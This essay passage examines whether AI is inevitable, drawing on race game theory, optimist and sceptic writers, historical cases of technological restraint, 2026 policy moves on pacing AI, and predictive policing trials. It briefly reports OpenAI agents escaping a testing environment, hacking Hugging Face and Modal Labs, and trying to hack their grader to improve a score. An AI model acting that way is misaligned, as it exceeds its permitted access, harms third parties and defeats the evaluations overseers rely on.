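| A restrains | 30, 30 | −10, 20 |
| A races | 20, −10 | 0, 0 |

If B restrains, A now gets 30 by restraining and only 20 by racing. If B races, A still does better to race, getting 0 rather than −10. Joint restraint and a joint race are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. This is a stag hunt, named after a story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. If A thinks that B will restrain with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 30*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 40*p* − 10, from restraint and 20*p* from racing, so restraint has the higher expected payoff when *p* is more than one half.

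Inspection lowers that threshold. If inspectors would catch B racing early enough for A to end up with −5 instead of −10, A needs to think only that B is more than one-third likely to restrain itself. Fear of defeat raises the threshold. If A would end up with −40, as a state might if it expected its rival to dominate it, A must be more than 80% sure that B will restrain itself. The spread of knowledge also makes restraint harder, because it adds rivals. If ten developers are each 90% likely to restrain themselves, and one racer is enough to spoil the arrangement, the chance that any one developer's nine rivals will all hold back is only 39%.

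The word "unstoppable" fits only the prisoner's dilemma, and even there only under further assumptions. In that table, a government could make restraint the better choice for both companies by fining each racer 15, though nobody can fine a great power. Repeating the game can also help. If each developer restrains itself until the other races, and races from then on, neither gains by racing first as long as there is at least an even chance of another round. But a company whose AI builds better AI might gain so large a lead that there is no next round.

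A race in a stag hunt looks the same from the outside as a race in a prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, believing that a race is inevitable changes nothing, since each developer would race anyway, but in the stag hunt that belief lowers *p* and so helps bring the race about. Amodei wrote in January that the belief in inevitable doom was "false and self-fulfilling", and his belief in an inevitable race may have been self-fulfilling as well.

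By September he was describing something closer to a stag hunt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack into the program that was grading them. The damage was slight, but he feared that in six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the Internet, a loss that every company would share. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no laboratory had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to go on at full speed for much longer.

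Some observers suspect commercial motives behind the calls for pacing. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the calls may be sincere but adds that the leading laboratories would also find the extra time useful. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubts that spending billions on a race for the biggest models is the best sales pitch. If they are right, restraint is more likely to hold, because a company with its own reasons to slow down gains less by racing alone.

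### Three strengths of the claim

People who call AI inevitable may mean that it will come no matter what anyone does, that it will come unless many parties act together to stop it, or that it will come at about its present speed. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Amodei's remark about the transistor comes close to saying that AI will come whatever anyone does. This is nearly true of AI that already exists, since nobody can delete every copy of a model that its developer has published. It is much less certain for the next generation, which needs chips, electricity and billions of dollars. Rivalry can't establish that AI is unstoppable, because it explains only what rivals do when they act separately, not whether they could stop AI by acting together.

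Rivalry, money and the spread of knowledge support the claim that AI will come unless many parties act together, which was Anthropic's position in June 2026. But the claim doesn't justify resignation, because it shows who would have to act. A single company or small country may conclude, often rightly, that its own refusal would achieve little. In a stag hunt, though, where each party prefers to hold back if the others do, a refusal that others can see and check makes them more willing to hold back too.

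The claim about speed is the weakest of the three. In January Amodei extrapolated from a decade of steady improvement and concluded that, if it continued, AI would surpass people at essentially everything within a few years. He thought the most anyone could achieve was "a slight moderation". By September he believed that the pace had risen sharply and that companies and governments could and should reduce it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but says the industry must slow down enough to steer. This position is internally consistent, but it is a considerable retreat from the one he held in January.

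How quickly AI arrives may also matter more to the people affected than whether it arrives. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger of something going seriously wrong. A town whose main employer is automating its offices can retrain people over ten years, but hardly over one. Technological defeatism often depends on confusing the claim that AI will arrive with a claim about how soon, as when someone argues that AI will come eventually and concludes that a school must buy it this year.

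### Andreessen and the unconditional benefit

Marc Andreessen, co-author of Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, now invests in AI through his firm, Andreessen Horowitz. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called AI possibly the best thing "our civilization has ever created", as Shin (2023) reports. He argues that more intelligent people tend to do better at school and work and to live longer, so a technology that adds to everyone's intelligence should improve almost everything people care about. He imagines a patient tutor for every child and a capable assistant for every scientist, doctor and official. NAB Amplify notes that he considers developing AI a moral obligation.

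Andreessen expects the gains to spread whoever owns the technology, because owners earn the most by selling to as many customers as possible. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, supports this with the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their innovations create. Most of the rest reaches consumers as lower prices. This is Andreessen's best argument, and falling AI prices are consistent with it. But Nordhaus's estimate is an average for American business over the second half of the twentieth century, when patents expired, competitors copied innovations, and the government sometimes broke up monopolies. It doesn't show what owners would keep under other rules, and it leaves out harms that prices don't reflect.

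Andreessen's manifesto says AI can save lives "if we let it", a line quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), so its one condition is that everyone else stay out of the way. Jones (2023) reports that Andreessen describes markets and innovation as a "techno-capital machine" that "spirals continuously upward", which is an optimistic form of determinism. He also writes, in a passage that 404 Media quotes, that slowing AI will cause deaths and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder".

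Delay can do real harm. Amodei says that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But Andreessen counts only the deaths that delay causes, not those it prevents. By his reasoning, a regulator who made a company test a drug before selling it would be a murderer if the drug worked, and would get no credit if the tests showed it was poisonous.

Andreessen also cares who controls AI. In his June essay he calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all, because he expects China's government to use AI to control its population. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) treat American technological supremacy as a political issue as important as any other, and bad government policy as the main threat to start-ups. Someone who thought AI was good by nature would have no reason to care which country led. Andreessen seems to think AI does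 good when Americans develop it in lightly regulated markets, which is a political position and needs a political defence. He doesn't seem to have retreated from it, and on New Year's Day his firm re-aired a 2023 conversation between Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) about the manifesto.

### Amodei and the conditional benefit

Amodei made a more careful case in October 2024, in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks what would happen in the five to ten years after someone builds "powerful AI", his term for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can work unaided for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. For any task, he proposes asking how much faster it would go with more intelligence, as an economist might ask how much an air force short of planes would gain from more pilots. He lists five limits on what intelligence can do: the speed of the physical world, missing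 data, problems too complex to predict, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics.

He is most confident about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of progress in the field. The same few researchers make many of these discoveries, and many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He takes this as a sign that biology is short of talent, and concludes that millions of tireless AI biologists could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

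He is less confident about poverty, because corruption and weak institutions are harder to overcome with intelligence. His "dream scenario" is annual growth of 20% in the developing world, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years. At that rate, the region's income per head, which he puts at about $2,000, would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's is around $13,000, so the region would catch up only at about the end of his range, and population growth would delay it further. He says none of this will happen by default.

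He makes no promises about democracy and peace, seeing "no strong reason" to think that AI favours them. He notes that the Internet may have helped authoritarian governments more than people expected, which is close to what Morozov argued in 2011. Yet he hopes that everyone will have an AI adviser in their pocket with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped to bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, and that dictators will be "powerless to block or censor" it. Western officials had similar hopes for Twitter. When Iran's government shut off almost all Internet access in January 2026, an adviser stored on a phone could have kept working, but protesters would still have had no network to organise on.

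Amodei also worries about people who opt out of AI's benefits, and compares them to Luddites and opponents of vaccines. He rules out coercing them and hopes that better scientific understanding will change their minds. He doesn't discuss whether some of them might have good reasons, a question Morozov would want to ask.

The essay says that AI's basic development and "many (not all)" of its benefits seem inevitable because market forces drive them, whereas people's actions can greatly change the risks. This contrast suits a company that sells AI, and his own discussion of poverty contradicts it, since there the poor benefit only if governments and charities work hard to reach them. His later essays are more cautious. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he warns that very fast growth may bring extreme inequality that is hard to reverse, and that lasting job losses may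 be "an intrinsic property of the technology", which is also a determinist idea, though a pessimistic one. He proposes wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff and, if necessary, long-term income support, all of which assume that governments can change who gains.

Those who believe in AI's benefits can now cite results as well as forecasts. In mathematics, they can cite the long-open conjectures that AI proved in 2026. In biology, Amodei points to two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaFold and AlphaProteo. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and its creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. AlphaProteo designs new proteins that bind to chosen targets.

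These results support Amodei's view of what intelligence can do, and his list of limits explains why mathematics can move faster than medicine. A proof needs no patients or approval, but a protein that binds to its target in a laboratory still has to become a drug. Amodei says that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulation. He would shorten this by letting regulators accept AI simulations in place of some experiments, once those methods work. Somebody would then have to decide when a simulation was good enough, so even the benefit he is surest of depends on an institution's judgement.

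### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also reject determinism, but they don't trace enthusiasm for AI to neoliberalism. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the Internet, which changed a great deal while people remained in control of them. They distinguish three processes that people usually conflate when they discuss the speed of AI: researchers improve the methods, companies turn the methods into products, and organisations change how they work to use the products. The pace of the third depends on how quickly institutions can change, however fast the research goes.

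Narayanan and Kapoor use the electric factory as their historical example. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came only when they redesigned the whole building around the production line. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same delay in high-stakes uses of prediction, such as judging which defendants will reoffend, where most systems still used simple statistical methods that were decades old. They also cite a survey which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

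They take the spread of knowledge at least as seriously as Amodei does. They think governments could not keep powerful models in a few hands, and that trying to would leave everyone dependent on the security of a few companies. They would spend the effort on resilience, for example by making software and public health systems better able to withstand attacks. So they largely accept that AI will come but deny that its effects will arrive as fast as the research advances or that the technology will determine them.

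In the year since, their forecast of slow adoption has looked less accurate, at least in software. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Programmers can adopt AI quickly because they can run the code and see whether it works. Hospitals and courts have no such test, and it is too early to know whether they will take as long as the factories did. The distinction between invention and adoption still holds either way, because organisations set the rate of adoption even when it is fast.

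Morozov, Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that institutions decide what AI does to people, but they differ over what those institutions should do. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about concentrated power, which is one reason they oppose limits on who may hold powerful models, but they mostly want existing institutions to adapt to AI sensibly. Morozov thinks that is too modest. He wants institutions to have purposes of their own, which might include refusing AI or funding a different kind.

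## Can governments and companies choose the pace of AI?

People have several times held back technologies that were profitable or that rivals wanted, so such restraint is possible. None of these cases closely matches AI, but they have run long enough to show what people gave up, who made the decision and whether the restraint lasted.

### Spliced genes, supersonic airliners and clones

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and splice it into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments, and scientists seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California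 and replaced the moratorium with rules. Experiments that looked more dangerous required more secure laboratories, and many experiments had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American work in the field, made such rules a condition of its grants.

The seven-month pause hindered research less than the rules did, and the rules also affected who made the first commercial product. A Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to borrow a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site, and failed there. Genentech, a new company, built its insulin gene from chemicals, which the rules did not cover, and announced success in 1978. The NIH relaxed the rules from 1979 because the feared escapes had not happened.

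In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did not think that scientists alone should decide whether recombinant DNA research was safe. It halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months while a panel of residents, including a nurse and a structural engineer, heard the evidence.

In 1974, as with AI, the researchers themselves warned of the risks. But their field was small, nobody had a product to sell, and a single agency paid for most of the work. AI companies raise their own money, so no agency can attach conditions to it.

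The American supersonic airliner programme looks more like a race. President Kennedy announced it in June 1963, a day after Pan American took options on Concorde, the rival British and French airliner. Supporters warned that the United States would lose its lead in aviation. Opponents objected to sonic booms, airport noise, possible harm to the atmosphere, and the price. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to end its funding, the Senate by 51 to 46. The government had spent about a billion dollars without getting an aircraft, and Boeing dismissed thousands of workers around Seattle, where jobs were already scarce.

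Britain, France and the Soviet Union kept developing supersonic airliners after Congress stopped funding the American one. Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003 and never recovered its development costs. The American decision did not stop its rivals, but it did the United States little harm because there was little money to be made. The United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban lasted more than fifty years before President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. AI, by contrast, is worth a great deal to the companies that sell it. Congress could also end the airliner by refusing to fund it, but it would have to pass a law to stop an AI company.

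Human reproductive cloning, which would produce a baby with the same genes as an existing person, is the closest example of a technology that the whole world declined. In 1997, within weeks of the news that Scottish scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people. Dozens of countries later made it a crime. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005, and the US Congress never passed a ban. Even so, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Technical difficulty doesn't fully explain this, since Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018.

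Restraint on human cloning held across rival countries, despite patchy enforcement, because hardly anyone wanted to break it. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and a doctor with that success rate in humans would have been responsible for miscarriages and sick babies. No army or industry stood to gain. The restraint mostly burdened stem-cell researchers, because some countries also banned their work on cloned embryos. This is the weakest of the three cases as a guide to AI, because it shows only that agreement is easy when the temptation to break it is small.

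### Whether anyone gives up a valuable technology

Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, collected cases like these in her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. She wrote it to challenge the assumption, which she had met among people who feared AI, that slowing it was hopeless. Her list includes nuclear power, geoengineering and a vaccine against group A streptococcus, the bacterium that causes strep throat and rheumatic fever. American regulators blocked human trials of that vaccine from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year. She concludes that societies do resist technologies that would be very valuable.

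The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, took the opposite view in a 2025 essay, *The Future of AI Is Already Written*. They compare humanity to a stream that follows the easiest path into a valley. Applied to Grace's list, their view implies that people give up only what they can do without. Germany, for example, closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023, but it could use coal, gas and wind instead.

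This reply has some force, but it can become circular. If abandoning a technology is enough to show that it wasn't valuable, no example could count against the claim. The streptococcus vaccine had no good substitute for people in poor countries, and regulators stopped it anyway. Grace's method also has a weakness, much like that of Kevin Kelly's list of inventions. She collects cases of successful resistance, which leaves open how often resistance failed.

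Her cases also show that restraint can be a mistake. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out caused more than 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly through coal pollution. Holding back the vaccine may have caused more deaths than that.

Of the cases on her list, biological weapons should worry advocates of an AI agreement most. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme. The convention did not provide for inspections, so the Americans had no reliable way to find out.

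School phone bans are a more recent and more modest reversal. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits recalls in Fast Company Middle East's *AI's dominance is not inevitable, according to a tech ethicist* that smartphones and social media had come to seem a fact of life. Then evidence of harm to teenagers' mental health accumulated, and American school districts began to ban phones. He concludes, "What seemed fixed turned out to be alterable." The bans show that technological defeatism, the belief that people can only adapt, was wrong about schools. But they apply only during the school day, and they show little about controlling production, since companies sell as many phones as before. It is also unclear how much good the bans do. A 2025 University of Birmingham study of 30 English secondary schools found no better mental wellbeing among pupils at the schools with strict rules.

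Eisikovits advises people to notice who says AI is inevitable, because the companies saying so depend on its adoption. He grants that the argument from military rivalry "has real purchase", but fears that accepting it completely would favour arms races over arms control.

### Two models disappear for nineteen days

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive goods, against Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the department barred the company from giving foreigners access, and that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone late that night. The company had released Fable widely only that week. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reports that Anthropic received the order that afternoon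 and disagreed with how the government had handled the matter.

Officials worried that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove (2026) calls this a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was not clear what changes or assurances had satisfied the officials.

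A government took a leading AI system off the market in a few hours, and Anthropic complied although it disagreed. This shows that AI can be controlled even after it goes on sale. The order worked because Anthropic keeps its models' weights on computers it controls. If it had published them, the order would not have affected people who had already downloaded a copy.

The order also governed who could use the models, but it did not limit how fast Anthropic could build the next ones. The company released their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. The episode is also a poor example of a society choosing the pace of a technology because the officials who made the choice left outsiders unable to tell what standard the models had met.

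### From a letter to draft laws

The summer's other pause was voluntary. It followed the attack by OpenAI's agents that Amodei later gave as a reason for slowing down. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that the incident forced OpenAI to pause training. A leading company therefore stopped work while its rivals did not, which should never happen under the simplest model of the race. But it stopped after an accident, which gives a company private reasons to do so.

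A week later employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories. By early August 1,324 people had signed, according to Willison (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they wanted Washington to back international work on the methods and rules needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. They did not ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the call in a statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that the world would need to pace the technology "at some point in the future".

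The request for a way to slow AI development fits the lesson of the Biological Weapons Convention, even if it is easy to mock when it comes from people who are speeding that development up. The lesson is that a promise nobody can check is worth little, and the means of checking take years to build.

Dario Amodei went further in September, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same continuing access that its employees have, as bank supervisors in the United States sometimes have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders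 confirm that it is, not halting training.

He also said he had seen little sense in the 2023 proposals for a pause because the models of that time could not act in the world or deceive people effectively, so researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. This is a reasonable answer to people who think a pause in 2023 would have been better, but it also means that the case for slowing down grows only as the systems become dangerous, which leaves little time to build institutions that could slow development.

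Parekh argues that the Hugging Face hack, which started this debate, looks more like the work of a defective, badly trained model than of one that was too clever. If so, the remedy might be quality standards like those for aircraft parts, rather than a limit on the pace of development. Amodei would probably answer that companies train models badly because they are in a hurry. Both explanations could be true, but they lead to different laws, and only Amodei's requires rivals to slow down together.

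Other developers supported the September call. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers had mixed reactions. In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and general pacing of the most advanced models. The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next.

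In the same essay, he argues that one company can change the others without a law, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up everyone.

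On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman made a different proposal, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Laboratories would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested setting the limits by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each word, a model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that did come. If the words of a two-word text got probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen each time among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so each limit would set the lowest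 perplexity a model was allowed to have.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Companies can make a model much better at a task by rewarding it for success, even if it predicts text no better, so a perplexity limit would push them towards that kind of training. The limit would have the same fault as BinCam's league table, because perplexity could stay within bounds while the capabilities people worry about grew.

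### What Washington and Beijing agreed

On 29 September, between Amodei's two essays, the heads of the leading companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump also backed building more data centres at the event.

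On 3 December the White House said that the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These deadlines make the accord more than symbolic, but an auditor checks whether a company follows its own procedures, and a company can do that without slowing its AI development.

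*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

The talks with China have gone less far. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which followed a summit in September. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China said in its account of the meeting that AI should stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement. None of this limits how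 fast either country may develop AI. A hotline would still be useful, because without one each side would have to guess whether a rogue system on its networks was an attack.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises Amodei for building his plan around the democracies. It argues that risks on the scale he describes call for a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations, and for verification that draws on decades of arms control. Arms control is the right place to look, though its record is mixed. Missile inspections succeeded, but the Soviet Union ran secret germ laboratories despite a treaty banning biological weapons. Chips and data centres are easier to find than the fermenters used to grow germs, because they need so much electricity, but inspectors would still have to learn what the computers are doing.

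### Capture and collusion

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. He meant that a leading company was asking for rules that would suit it. The suspicion seems reasonable, since such rules often burden newcomers more than established firms. Karpf, who shares none of Sacks's enthusiasm for unregulated AI, pointed out that Anthropic was in the lead and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked to slow the race. He would grant that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but would still not leave the industry to regulate itself.

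Some of the companies' proposals support the charge. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an OpenAI framework, found that the framework specified preemption, the overriding of state laws, in far more detail than the measurements and thresholds on which everything else depended. Companies would therefore be freed from state laws before their new obligations had been worked out. In October, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) described a confidential Anthropic draft under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A threshold that high would seldom restrict Anthropic's own models.

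But the charge fits the November plan less well. Outside evaluators, a power to block risky training and a required wait before a new model can help build the next one would all affect the leading company first, and that company is Anthropic. Anthropic may still benefit from a delay if it preserves the company's lead. Sacks would need to show that the burden would fall on smaller firms. A rule can also benefit its proposer while protecting the public, as when a careful manufacturer lobbies for a safety standard it already meets.

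The companies also face the opposite complaint, that they are conspiring. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, because that harms buyers. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent the coordinated pause Anthropic had raised as a possibility. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an agreement to restrict output (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Executives can favour the same policy without conspiring, so the suit may well fail, but it gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise silence.

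Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks on safety. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. A limit set by Congress would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obeyed it would not be making an agreement with each other.

In the United States, the rivalry between companies that defenders of the inevitability claim describe as a force nobody chose is partly a result of antitrust law, which requires companies to compete. Legislators who wanted a slower race could amend that law, but they have no such power over the rivalry with China.

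### Who sets the pace, and of what

Morozov usually asks who decides on a technology and for whose benefit. This paragraph applies his question to the events of 2026, but the conclusions are not his. A few Commerce Department officials, the heads of half a dozen companies, and two presidents made that year's decisions. Amodei writes that "society must have a say" and that a slower pace would leave time for public deliberation. But his three steps give roles to evaluators, companies and governments, and none to the office workers who may lose their jobs to AI.

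Morozov would also probably distrust the word "pace", because it suggests that AI can develop in only one direction and that we can choose only how fast. That is close to the habit he calls solutionism, which is deciding what the problem is before discussing it. In *The AI We Deserve* (2024), an essay in *Boston Review*, he asked what AI could be like, and choosing a pace doesn't answer that question. But pace can still affect direction, since a town that has two years to decide what its schools should use AI for can consider more possibilities than one that has two months.

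Opposition to data centres has involved more of the public than anything the companies have proposed. Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a moratorium on building new ones, to give democracy a chance to catch up, so he evidently does not think AI is beyond control. Marx (2026), in *Bernie Sanders si sbaglia sull'intelligenza artificiale*, cites polls in which more than 70% of Americans oppose data centres near their communities, and lists complaints about higher electricity bills, power lines across people's land, contaminated water and constant noise. Marx thinks Sanders is wrong to respond to the companies' exaggerated statements about their products. AI's results in mathematics have since weakened that objection, but the local complaints don't depend on how capable the models are.

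A community's refusal has limited effect, because the company can build in the next county. It is also a crude way to judge a technology, since people who dislike the noise may not object to what the computers do. Cambridge's panel did better in 1976. Its members spent months learning enough biology to question the scientists, then let the research go ahead under conditions somewhat stricter than the government's.

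## Do AI tools solve social problems?

A panel like the one in Cambridge can judge a technology better if it knows what the technology does in use. Researchers have now tested AI tools on several of the problems Morozov wrote about. If AI were good by its nature, these trials should show similar tools helping wherever people install them. If Morozov is right about solutionism, they may show tools improving the number their makers chose while missing important causes of the problem.

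### Predictive policing

In the early 2010s police forces began buying software that uses records of past crimes to forecast where the next ones will happen. In *How Facebook Could Get You Arrested*, a *Guardian* essay of March 2013, Morozov compared this software with Amazon's recommendations, joking that anyone who had stolen a bicycle might also be interested in robbing a grocery store. He allowed that "the promise of predictive policing might be real", but objected that private companies would write the software and keep it secret, so nobody outside could find out what biases it contained. He also imagined Facebook scoring its users for suspicious behaviour and reporting them to the police before they had committed any crime.

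The best-known product, PredPol, borrowed its method from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Burglaries can follow a similar pattern, because burglars return to streets they know. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divided the map into small squares and estimated the rate of crime in each one at time *t* as

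λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here μ is the square's usual rate, and the sum runs over the earlier crimes there, at times *t*ᵢ. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω determines how fast that effect fades. Suppose a square usually has one burglary every hundred days, so μ is 0.01 a day, and θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 a day. Just after a burglary the rate is 0.03 a day, three times the usual, and a week later it is about 0.02.

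Mohler and colleagues tested such forecasts in two police divisions in Kent, England, and three in Los Angeles. In Los Angeles, a random draw decided each day whether officers patrolled the software's squares or squares picked by a crime analyst. Across the two forces, the software's squares captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' squares. In Los Angeles, patrols that followed the software reduced crime by 7.4% on average, while patrols that followed the analysts had no significant effect. This is the best evidence for predictive policing, but two of the researchers, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, had co-founded PredPol.

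RAND, a research organisation that does not sell crime-forecasting software, studied a 2012 trial of it in Shreveport, Louisiana. According to The Journalist's Resource, three police districts used forecasts of property crime while three carried on as before. RAND reports that the comparison districts also paid officers overtime for special operations, but sent them to places that had recently had property crimes. The trial therefore compared the software with a cheap older method, and *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014) found no statistical evidence that the software reduced crime.

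Six districts are too few to prove much. There are only 20 ways to split them into two groups of three, so even if the three with forecasts had all done best, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* advises later researchers to make sure both groups put in the same effort. It also warns that the forecasts' accuracy could change as criminals react to police operations.

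The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 forecasts that PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a later report of the predicted type of crime, a success rate of under half a per cent. The reporters counted only squares that no officer had visited. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that when an officer visits a square and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the officer deterred the crime.

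Comparing that figure with random guessing makes the software look slightly better but no more useful. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 670 of PredPol's squares. If a certain type of crime happened once a day somewhere in the city, a square picked at random would be right about 0.15% of the time. The software may have beaten chance, but an officer following it would still have had to watch more than 230 squares to be present at one crime.

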